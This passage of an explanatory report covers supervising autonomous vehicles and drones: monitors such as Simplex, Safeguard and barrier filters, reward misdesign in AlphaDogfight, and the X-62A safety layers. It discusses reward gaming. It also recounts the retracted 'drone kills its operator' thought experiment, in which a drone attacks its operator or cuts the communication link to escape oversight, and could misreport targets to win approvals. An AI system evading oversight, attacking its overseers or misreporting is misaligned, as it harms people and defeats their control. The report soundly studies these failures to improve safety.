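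Each kind of help creates new requirements. If a person is to confirm whether the boat has detected a swimmer, the boat has to send her pictures, mark what it has detected and slow down while it waits. She also needs to know what it will do if she doesn't answer. Johnson and colleagues caution against simply maximising information, since too much can be as much of a problem as too little.

When the link drops, the supervisor can no longer observe or direct the boat, and the boat can't report that the channel blocks its way home. She has to predict what it will do. If she knows that the channel rule outranks the return rule, and where the boat will wait, she can send a launch to the right spot. The precedence rule must therefore be one that she can remember and the software can execute.

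Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks with simulated robots. Their work shows that engineers can build a system with the method, but because the contest compared whole teams, the results don't separate the method's effect from the skill of the people who used it.

### One commander, several aircraft

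Broad orders become more useful as the number of vehicles grows. In *The impact of human-automation collaboration in decentralized multiple unmanned vehicle control*, people guided a simulated network of uncrewed vehicles that had to find, track and neutralise targets. The vehicles' software divided up the tasks, and each person set goals through an interface. Human guidance improved performance by up to 50%. This supports having a person set goals for software that plans quickly but copes badly with unexpected events, though the figure doesn't show whether goals work better than detailed plans.

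The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried the idea with aircraft in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) summarises DARPA's account. Uncrewed military aircraft had needed at least one operator each, but in CODE one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. In some trials, communications were offline and GPS was unavailable, so the aircraft, like the harbour boat, had only the orders they already carried. The summary is evidence that one person can command a group this way, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the aircraft follow the commander's intent.

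A later DARPA programme, OFFSET, tested much larger groups of air and ground robots at US Army urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) used objective and subjective measures to assess the workload of one team's commander during the final field exercise. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the study found that one person could supervise 100 robots, but that the workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. An average would hide this, because a commander who is comfortable for most of a mission may be overloaded when several robots need an answer.

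Grosvenor and colleagues at the company MSBAI present their own design for supervising teams of aircraft. A person sets the mission's goals and limits. A slow planning layer chooses a course or assigns roles, a faster layer turns the choice into short movements, and a third layer carries them out and reports any deviation. Written rules reject a tactic if too few aircraft are active or too few can communicate. They also prevent the planner from switching tactics too quickly and impose a set fallback if no normal tactic is allowed.

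Grosvenor and colleagues report tests only in simulation. A run counted as a success if at least half of the team's aircraft reached the objective. In one comparison, further training raised the success rate from 56.1% to 69.5%, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. They explain that the software weighs the distance between aircraft against other factors, and that they have not yet made it a hard limit. In Miller's terms, the rule on distance is a policy, though a supervisor would probably expect it to be a prohibition.

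The runs with 200 aircraft measured the simulator's speed, and none of the reported results measures how well a person could supervise the team. The learned controller was given the course as an input in its tests, so they don't show whether the planning layer would choose the tactic a commander intended.

### How much detail to give

A detailed order takes longer to write and gives the supervisor more chances to make a mistake. If the harbour survey has 40 lines, each with a start, an end and a speed, she has to enter 120 values. With an independent 1% chance of error in each (an invented figure), the chance of at least one mistake is

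1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 0.70

With five selections, as in Miller's prototype, it would be about 5%. But the software then has to fill in the other 115 values, and it may choose some that she wouldn't have wanted. If she sets k of the n values herself, gets each wrong with probability e, and the software gets each of the rest wrong with probability w, the expected number of mistakes is

k × e + (n − k) × w

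A supervisor who enters all 120 values makes 1.2 mistakes on average. If the supervisor enters only five and the software fills in the rest, the average falls to about 0.6 when w, the software's error rate per value, is 0.5%, but rises to about 2.4 when w is 2%. Broad orders are therefore better only where the software fills in details more reliably than the supervisor does.

Detailed orders also leave gaps. A list of 40 survey lines doesn't cover what to do when a yacht has anchored across line 17, and a boat with no other instructions may stop there. A boat ordered to map the whole area can go round the yacht and come back later. But it could also go through the start of a swimming race that the supervisor knows about and its software has no record of.

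She can specify some things in more detail than others. The software can probably arrange survey lines and allow for the tide better than she can, so she should leave those to it. She should spend her time on facts it can't learn, such as the race, and give it the course as a closed area with start and end times.

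## How can a limit be enforced on a controller that nobody fully trusts?

Marking the site of a swimming race as closed keeps a survey boat out only if every program that can steer the boat follows the restriction. Engineers can sometimes prove that a short program will do so by checking everything its code could do. They can't do this for a large route planner, or for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Testing can also miss serious flaws. Cruise's robotaxis had driven about five million miles by the time one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

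In run-time assurance, a monitor much simpler than the main control program checks the vehicle while it moves, and hands control to a backup before that program can break a limit. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, and don't need to prove the complicated control program correct.

### Simplex

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

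Sha illustrates the principle with a program that sorts lists. A new, fast sorting program may contain mistakes, so the system checks each list before using it. If a list is out of order, the system sorts it again with BubbleSort, a slow method known to be correct. The final list is correct whatever the new program does, and would be even if a person sorting by hand replaced the program.

A vehicle can't throw away a bad command and start again, because by then it has moved. The check therefore has to look ahead:

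1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "continue north at 20 metres per second".
2. The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the vehicle within its limits after that command.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command to the actuators.
4. If it couldn't, the switch disconnects the complex controller and the backup takes over, perhaps by braking and hovering.
5. Once the vehicle is safely away from the limit, the monitor may return control.

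The recovery region is the set of states from which the backup can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that Simplex switches to the backup at the edge of this region. If the monitor waits any longer, even a perfect backup can't help. The paper also describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, which runs an elaborate controller alongside a second one based on the older 747's control laws. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the range of flight that the 747's simpler design allowed.

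Engineers disagree about how much to prove before departure. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some require extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Others assume nothing about the backup and check its plans during the journey. The vehicle stores the last plan that passed and follows it if the next one fails. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that this second approach can be safe, and applied it to groups of F-16s whose neural networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. The approach allows a more capable backup, but the on-board computer has to finish each check in time.

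### What the ASTM standard asks for

The standards body ASTM has turned the idea into a design that drone makers can follow. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, divides the work among five components. Take a drone that surveys a field beside an airport:

| Component | Its job on the survey drone |
|---|---|
| Complex function | An off-the-shelf autopilot flies the survey |
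| Input manager | Rejects impossible readings and checks the sensors against one another |
| Safety monitor | Compares the distance to the airport boundary with the distance needed to stop |
| Switch | Connects the motors to one source of commands |
| Recovery function | Brakes and hovers |

The complex function can be anything not developed to accepted aviation standards, including a person. In the standard's own example, automatic ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the complex function. The other four components need evidence in proportion to the harm that a failure could cause.

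F3269 separates the bound, which the aircraft must never cross, from an earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. The designer has to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and make sure the switch always connects exactly one source. The designer should also keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, and shouldn't use the monitor as an excuse for a poor autopilot.

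The protection covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM calls this range of conditions coverage. If the drone's monitor works in any wind but the drone can hover only in winds below 12 metres per second (an invented figure), a stronger wind takes it out of coverage, even though the monitor is still running. The standard requires the designer to work out the coverage and keep the aircraft inside it.

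### How far from the fence to act

A geofence is a boundary that software stores as coordinates. Suppose the survey drone flies straight at one at speed v. For a reaction delay t after the monitor acts, the drone continues at full speed and covers vt metres. It then brakes at a constant rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/2a metres. The monitor therefore has to act while the distance to the fence is still at least

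vt + v²/2a

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, this is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

At 10 metres per second the drone needs a buffer of only 17.5 metres, so a fixed buffer would be too short for a fast drone or needlessly long for a slow one. Only the speed towards the fence matters, so a drone flying parallel to the fence could safely come much closer.

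The result is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 76.7 metres to stop, and a monitor that acted 60 metres from the fence would let it cross by almost 17 metres. The designer has to assume the weakest braking possible in the permitted weather, which makes the monitor act earlier than necessary on calm days.

She also needs a rule for returning control to the autopilot. If the drone reacts faster than the half second she allowed, it soon has more distance than it needs. If the monitor returned control then, the autopilot could speed up again and the monitor would have to interrupt it again, perhaps several times a second. ASTM advises designers to prevent this rapid switching, which engineers call chattering. The monitor could, for example, keep control until the drone has stopped or turned away.

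### Safeguard

NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard, a geofencing device that works separately from a drone's autopilot. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes it as a Simplex design. Before a flight, the operator loads one region to stay inside and any number of regions to stay out of. The device adds two inner lines, whose distance from the real boundary changes with the drone's speed. When the drone reaches the first line, the device warns the autopilot, which can still turn back. If the drone reaches the second, the device treats the autopilot as failed and triggers a separate mechanism, such as a parachute or a power cut.

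Safeguard uses two methods to decide whether the drone is inside a region. One draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. The developers verified both algorithms with formal methods (mathematical proof) and found awkwardly shaped regions that ordinary tests might have missed.

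In one series of flights, Young and colleagues left Safeguard unconnected while a drone repeatedly crossed a boundary, and found no false alarms or missed detections. In another, a drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a no-fly zone over a road junction. It backed away after a warning, approached again, and backed away twice more. The researchers then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warnings, and Safeguard made the drone land before it reached the zone.

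A later NASA team let Safeguard cut a drone's motor wire with a small explosive charge. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights totalling four hours. Safeguard actually cut the wire in two of them, the first time during an unplanned failure. When the operator switched the drone to automatic flight, it surged upwards, began an emergency landing and drifted towards the boundary with the wind. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary. This is better evidence than a staged failure because nobody had chosen the fault.

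The second drone flew at the boundary on purpose, at 4.9 metres per second and a height of about 30 metres. After the cut, it travelled another 15 metres before landing in a net. A falling drone needs its own version of the switching rule. Without air resistance, it falls from height H in √(2H/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the monitor must act at a distance of at least

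vt + v√(2H/g)

Height now matters as well as speed. At 20 metres per second and 120 metres up, the drone would travel about 99 metres forward as it fell. Wind and the lift from slowing propellers can carry it further. Geuther and colleagues found that the two drones went 3.1 and 6.1 metres further than the simple calculation predicted, about a fifth and a third of the total distance. Safeguard's extra margins covered the difference.

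Four hours of flying is too little to establish how often Safeguard would cut the power by mistake. Even if it made no false cuts in that time, at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as one every 80 minutes, which would be far too often for a device that makes a working drone fall out of the sky.

### Correcting a command as little as possible

Full braking at 60 metres is abrupt when a small correction at 100 might have been enough. A control barrier function lets the monitor make such corrections. It is a formula, h, that is positive while the vehicle has room to spare and zero at the edge of the recovery region. For the survey drone, with d as its distance from the fence,

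h = d − vt − v²/2a

Distance to the fence alone would be a poor choice for h, because it is still positive at one metre, where a drone approaching at 20 metres per second can no longer stop in time.

The monitor accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant that the designer sets (a different α from the blending weight used for steering). If α is 0.5 per second, h may shrink each second at a rate of no more than half its current value. With 40 metres to spare, it may shrink at 20 metres per second, but with 4 metres to spare, at only 2. The permitted rate falls towards zero along with h, so h can't become negative.

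To turn this into a limit on commands, let u be the acceleration towards the fence, with braking as a negative number. The distance d falls at rate v, and v changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − u(t + v/a)

and the condition becomes

u ≤ (αh − v) / (t + v/a)

Suppose the autopilot wants to speed up by 2 metres per second squared while it is flying at 20 metres per second. What the motors receive depends on the distance:

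| Distance from fence | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 100 m | +5.5 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 100 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 80 m | 20 m | −1.8 m/s² | −1.8 m/s² |
| 60 m | 0 | −3.6 m/s² | −3.6 m/s² |

At 160 metres, the monitor does not change the command. At 100 metres, it lets the drone keep its speed but not increase it. The braking never exceeds 4 metres per second squared, the most the drone can manage, because h already includes that limit. The calculation assumes that commands take effect immediately and reserves the distance vt to allow for the delay.

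Of the commands that meet the condition, the monitor picks the one closest to the command it received. If the autopilot commands the drone to fly diagonally toward the fence, the monitor reduces only the part of the acceleration that points at the fence, so the drone can continue along the fence at full speed.

### An F-16 against its own limits

In September 2024, engineers tested a filter of this kind on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test new flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits.

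A jet can't stop in the air, so its backup was a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly simulated this turn from the jet's current position and used the smallest margin along the way as h. The radius of a level turn is

R = v² / (g tan φ)

where φ is the bank angle. A jet flying straight at a fence at 200 metres per second (an invented speed) needs about 2.4 kilometres to turn parallel to it at a 60-degree bank. At 75 degrees it needs only 1.1 kilometres, but the pilot then feels 3.9 times normal gravity, just under the limit of 4 that the engineers had set. The limit on g-forces therefore restricts how late the software can enforce the limit on position.

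Many barrier filters solve a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the one given. To save computation, this one instead took a weighted average of the pilot's and the backup's commands, as in shared steering. The backup's weight was close to 0 far from a limit and rose to 1 at the edge, so the pilot's command had no effect by the time it could have taken the jet across.

The jet stayed inside its geofence and between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, including during a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed several limits. But it exceeded the g-limit by fractions of a g, because the software used a simplified model of how the jet responds to commands. The mathematical guarantee covers the model, so engineers have to add a margin for the difference between the model and the aircraft. The jet also bobbed gently near an altitude limit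 while the pilot pushed against it. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to.

Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops such software, and the team judged its own results. Fourteen successes are also a small sample, since a system that failed one test in 20 would pass 14 in a row about half the time. But a deliberate attack by a pilot is a much harder test than routine flying, and the tests used a real jet, whereas earlier work on this method for aeroplanes had been done only in simulation. F3269 requires the switch to use exactly one source, so the blended command doesn't fit the standard neatly unless a designer treats the blend itself as the recovery function.

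### Shields for software that learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions and rewarding good results, so the program will try some bad actions during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a shield that enforces a rule written in temporal logic, during training and afterwards. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the learner chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe.

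One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Once opened, its inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds. It can let in up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow, so opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The same reasoning applies to a drone's stopping distance.

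Software finds these limits by treating the problem as a game between the shield and its environment. The environment may make any move the model allows, and the shield permits only actions that leave it able to avoid every forbidden state. For the tank, the game had 602 states. A vehicle on a 100-by-100 grid, with 20 speeds and 36 headings, has 7.2 million states, and a second such vehicle raises the total to about 52 trillion. Designers therefore have to use a coarse model that includes only what the rule depends on.

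If the model leaves out something that can really happen, such as water entering at 3 litres a second, the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues state this condition, and in their game any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield. The learner may also never learn to avoid unsafe actions, particularly if it gets the reward for the safe action that the shield substituted. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, and removing it could be more dangerous than never having used one.

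### Where the protection stops

Every monitor acts on a measured position, so a 15-metre error in the measurement in effect moves the fence by 15 metres. Geuther and colleagues found that moving Safeguard's GPS antennas from a lower tray to the top of the drone greatly reduced the error. Their device also cut the power if either of two GPS sources failed or if the two disagreed too much. This stops a drone from flying on without a reliable position, but a brief loss of signal could bring down a working drone. Two receivers beside the same tall building may also both be wrong at once, so Young and colleagues tested Safeguard with a second positioning system that used transmitters on the ground.

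The boundary must also be correct. A monitor enforces a mistyped coordinate as strictly as a correct one, and it can't enforce a closure marked by cones that the car's software hasn't detected.

A drone over an empty field can nearly always hover as a backup, but a car in fast traffic may have no safe backup. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and a monitor brakes the front car hard. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, she will hit the front car, because she needs a gap of 45 metres. The monitor can often avoid this by acting sooner, for example by blocking a move into a closed lane while staying in the present lane is still safe. It can't do so if the car has already entered the closed lane or the danger appears suddenly. In ASTM's terms, the car is then outside the monitor's coverage.

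Two monitors can also issue conflicting commands. The survey drone's geofence monitor might command it to brake while its collision monitor commands it to continue because a helicopter is approaching from behind. F3269 requires an arbitrator that picks one recovery function when this happens. The F-16 software combined its limits by using whichever had the smallest margin. This worked because a single manoeuvre, the level turn, could respect both the fence and the altitude limits. The drone may have no manoeuvre that satisfies both monitors, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit to break. NASA's work reported by Ancel (2024) handles several hazards together, including lost navigation, a lost link and a nearby obstacle, and ranks the possible responses by priority.

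People can switch monitors off, often for good reasons. One F-16 test ended when the pilot disengaged the software. NASA's wire cutter had one switch to disarm it and another to send its signal to a light instead, which the team needed in order to practise safely. But someone could launch with a switch in the wrong position, and Uber's test car had its factory-fitted automatic braking turned off when it killed Elaine Herzberg. A vehicle could be designed not to start its journey until the monitor signals that it is armed, with an override that only a named person can use.

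A monitor also does little when a vehicle fails to carry out an order. A drone that ignores an order to return can keep circling inside its geofence without triggering the monitor. A designer could address this by making the fence shrink towards the base once the order arrives, so that staying out becomes a violation. The backup would then need to be able to fly the drone home, because hovering would no longer keep it inside the fence.

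### Physical interlocks

An interlock makes an action impossible until a stated condition is met. Some interlocks are software, like the one on the Navy's drone boat, which an operator disabled by sending a message. A physical interlock might be a pin that holds the boat's propeller out of gear. A crew member would pull the pin at the end of the tow, and no message, bug or malicious program could remove it.

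The main advantage of a separate interlock is its independence from the autonomy software. If each fails once in 1,000 trips and the failures are unrelated, both fail on the same trip about once in a million trips. But if one software failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the interlock, such as the failure of a shared power supply, both fail about once in 100,000 trips. Engineers can reduce this overlap by giving the interlock its own sensors, power and processor. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the backup and the switching logic on a separate chip, so that malware in the main controller can't reach them.

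Interlocks are crude. Neither the pin nor the button that the Navy added to its drone boats measures the distance to harbour. A device that cuts a drone's power can't detect a crowd underneath, and a boat that loses power may drift into the shipping lane it was supposed to avoid. An interlock can prevent an action but can't make a vehicle carry out an order, such as returning to base.

They also need testing, because one that nobody has used for two years may have corroded in place. NASA's team tested its cutter circuit on eight flights, six with a light and two with a spare piece of wire, before connecting it to a drone's motor wire. A boat's crew could test the pin before each tow by briefly running the engine with the pin in and checking that the propeller stays still.

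## Do learned controllers and language models keep to the limits they are given?

A monitor or an interlock can block a bad command from any source, but how often it has to do so depends on the controller. Some controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the controller's behaviour and training shifts it towards whatever scores highest. Unless a shield blocks unsafe actions, a rule affects what the controller learns only if breaking the rule changes the score.

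### A missing rule and a cheap one

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that leaving an outcome out of the reward function makes the program indifferent to it. If a car earns points for progress and none for comfort, it may learn to accelerate and brake hard enough to make its passengers ill, because a rough ride scores no worse than a smooth one that makes the same progress.

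The obvious fix is to deduct points when the system breaches a limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a delivery drone earns 100 points for delivering a parcel and loses one point per second of flight. The direct route crosses a school's grounds, and the designer deducts 30 points for entering them.

| Route | Delivery | Flight time | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the school, 60 seconds | 100 | −60 | 0 | 40 |
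| Across the school, 20 seconds | 100 | −20 | −30 | 50 |

The drone learns to fly across the school because the 40 seconds it saves add more to its score than the 30-point penalty takes away. Its designer meant the penalty to forbid the crossing, but it only lowers the score. Raising the penalty to 50 would keep the drone out on this trip, but not on one where going round takes 80 seconds longer.

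The same arithmetic applies to risk. With a penalty of 50 points, a path along the school fence that gives the drone a 10% chance of drifting inside carries an average penalty of 5 points. If that path saves six seconds, the drone learns to take it. In Miller's terms, the supervisor's prohibition reached the software as a policy.

A crash penalty may have to be surprisingly large to solve this. Say a car earns one point per metre on a 1,000-metre trip and loses 100 for a crash. If it crashes halfway, it scores 400, which is more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. Knox and colleagues made this comparison for nine published reward functions for driving, and seven scored the crash higher.

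They also worked out how reliable a car would have to be before driving scored better than staying parked. If C is the penalty for a crash and p the chance of a trip without one, the two score the same when

1,000p + (1 − p)(500 − C) = 0

If a trip is worth 1,000 points, the crash penalty C must be about 100 million points for parking to score better than driving whenever the car crashes more than once in 100,000 trips. None of the nine published reward functions came close to requiring the safety of an ordinary human driver. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where crashes may not matter as much.

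Researchers keep penalties low because an untrained program crashes constantly, and if each crash loses it 100 million points, it soon learns never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That deals with the training problem, but even with the final penalty, the program can still trade a crash for enough reward elsewhere.

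Many designers also award points for habits that usually go with good driving. Of the 19 papers Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used such rewards. One paper's reward scheme deducted points for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This method catches obvious faults, but only in situations that come up during the trials.

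Designers also can't copy the right penalty from a standard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the main road-vehicle safety standards don't define safety in a form that a reward function can use. Some researchers therefore deduct a fixed amount for any collision, while others deduct more for faster impacts.

### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s. Eight teams entered the contest, which was a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme meant to increase pilots' trust in combat software. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and ran the contest. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

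Accurate head-on gun attacks accounted for much of the success of Heron's program. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the program turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. Pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face each other head-on. The rule prevents accidents and is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

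The scoring helps explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, list two ways for an aircraft to lose: taking too much damage in the opponent's line of fire, or dropping below 1,000 feet. The scoring didn't penalize near misses. Heron's program didn't disobey the 500-foot rule, because the contest's scoring didn't include it.

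Pope and colleagues built the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's program, which switched between three separately trained flying styles. The reward for one style favoured a position behind the opponent and penalised getting too close during a chase. For the two "shooter" styles, the team left out the terms for position and closeness. Without those terms, both shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

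The altitude limit shows how a reward can outweigh a penalty. For the shooters, the deduction for flying low was almost nothing at 1,400 feet, 2 points per step at 1,300 and nearly 4 at 1,200. A well-aimed shot from the best distance earned the more aggressive shooter about 3.7 points per step, so, ignoring the other terms, it still gained about 1.7 points per step by taking that shot at 1,300 feet. The designers had sensibly started the deduction above the real limit of 1,000 feet. An aircraft that went below that limit lost the fight, so the shooter had good reason to pull up eventually.

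Pope and colleagues also had to add the altitude penalty to the program that chose between the styles. Each style had learned to avoid the ground, but a risky sequence of switches could still take the aircraft too low. A system may break a limit even if each of its parts has separately learned to keep to it.

The contest was also a poor model of real combat because, as DeMay and colleagues acknowledge, the programs had perfect information about the state of the fight, which no real sensor provides. They also warn that rewards based on expert knowledge can encourage unintended behaviour. Even after training, one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day.

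### How the X-62A flights imposed the rules

DARPA had planned to test the programs on small drones next, but instead put them straight into the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 later used to test a safety filter. Programs from four developers flew it in the first round, with a safety pilot aboard to take over if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first test of its kind in the air.

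Near misses could now endanger people, so the teams imposed limits at several levels, starting with the software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team added one before the live flights. This was another rule that had gone unstated, and breaking it in a simulator did no damage.

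Johns Hopkins APL provided the next level, a framework that connected each learned program to the X-62A. The programs could not fly the aircraft without it. APL states that the framework implemented the training rules and safety protocols, and that APL staff monitored those rules in the software before a flight. It is unclear from APL's account whether the framework blocked a command that would break a rule or only reported it.

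The aircraft itself also had a much older protection, a system of "safety trips" first proven in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This is close to the Simplex design, with a person taking over after the automatic recovery. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to be going wrong for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve.

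The team also approached the dangerous manoeuvres gradually. The X-62A first flew defensively, then attacked, and only then flew nose to nose with the other jet, according to the Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The two came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from colliding. Even so, 2,000 feet is 20 times the distance at which Heron's program sometimes veered away in the simulator.

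These passes don't fit well with a general ban on facing off in training. Either the test flights had their own version of the rules or the ban has exceptions. Nobody outside the programme can check which limits applied without the wording of the rules.

### What the safety pilots did, and what the Air Force claims

The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* reports that the X-62A's two pilots monitored the aircraft, switched between programs to compare them, and stood ready to take control. They had a switch that could disengage the learned program independently, but according to Kohler, they never had to use it during the dogfights.

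Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, claimed more than this. He said the test campaign had "no violations of the training rules", and that those rules codify pilots' safety and ethical norms. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) cites a similar claim from a DARPA video that the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight.

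Both claims may well be true, but they describe the aircraft with all its protections. If the pilots never used the switch, then none of them judged a takeover necessary. The safety trips act automatically, and the public accounts don't report how often one disconnected a learned program. If that never happened, the programs probably stayed within those limits unaided. The aircraft could still have obeyed every training rule with 30 disconnections, but in large part because of a system from the 1990s.

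The team's working method suggests how much it relied on the trips. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trips let the team update a program and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Nobody can thoroughly verify a new version of a neural network in a few hours. Gray called the programs "completely unproven robots" but still rated every test as low risk, which makes sense only if the safety came from something other than the programs.

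Other details are missing or inconsistent. DARPA and the Air Force withheld the results of the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights took place before the dogfights began, whereas Kohler gives 21 as the total. The magazine also gives the speed as Mach 2, well above 1,200 mph. These differences don't undermine the main claim, but they and the unpublished number of engagements make it hard to work out a rate of compliance.

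The test conditions were easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A lacks real-world sensors and has not faced contested environments or uncooperative opponents. A program might keep its distance reliably when given the other aircraft's exact position, but less reliably when it has to estimate that position from noisy radar. Valpiani said there was no route to certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning.

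Engineers have also tried enforcing limits outside the learned program. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A while a separate safety filter corrected its commands. The network didn't have to learn the boundary, and the boundary could be changed without retraining the network. Singletary and colleagues flight-tested a similar filter, but with a human pilot in place of the network, so their tests don't show how a learned program behaves near a boundary.

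### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that had orders to destroy missile sites, with a human operator having the final say on each strike. According to the organisers' summary, reproduced in Willison (2023), training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. Gizmodo quotes Hamilton as saying that the designers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower instead.

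The story spread as a report of a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that it was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces his correction, in which he adds, "We've never run that experiment". He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. The Air Force gave a slightly different explanation in Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim*, saying that the remarks were anecdotal and that people had taken them out of context.

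The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done or how likely such behaviour is. But we can check its reasoning with a small calculation. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids striking three of them.

| What the drone does | Every site counts | Only approved sites count |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 |
| Attacks the operator, with a penalty of 50 | 50 | −50 |
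| Cuts off contact and strikes all ten | 100 | 0 |

In the middle column, the penalty makes attacking the operator a bad way to avoid a refusal, but cutting off contact carries no penalty and is the best choice. In the last column, points depend on the operator's approval, so a drone that prevents the operator from approving earns nothing. This resembles the off-switch game, in which a robot benefits from leaving the human able to stop it.

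If a drone's points depend on approval, it could score more by getting more approvals, for example by reporting uncertain targets as certain. The designer would have to check the accuracy of its reports separately.

The thought experiment also assumes a lot about the simulator. A program can learn to attack a tower only if the simulation contains a tower that it can destroy, lets it act after a refusal, and runs long enough for it to find the combination by chance. An engineer could remove any of these conditions. Hamilton called the outcome plausible, and it is plausible as a warning about careless scoring. But AlphaDogfight is better evidence for the general point because its programs were actually trained and found tactics that pilots' rules forbid.

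### Limits given in words

A language model can receive a limit as an ordinary sentence, such as "stay out of the school grounds". Some designs let a language model choose a vehicle's goals and leave the steering to a conventional controller. In others, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements itself.

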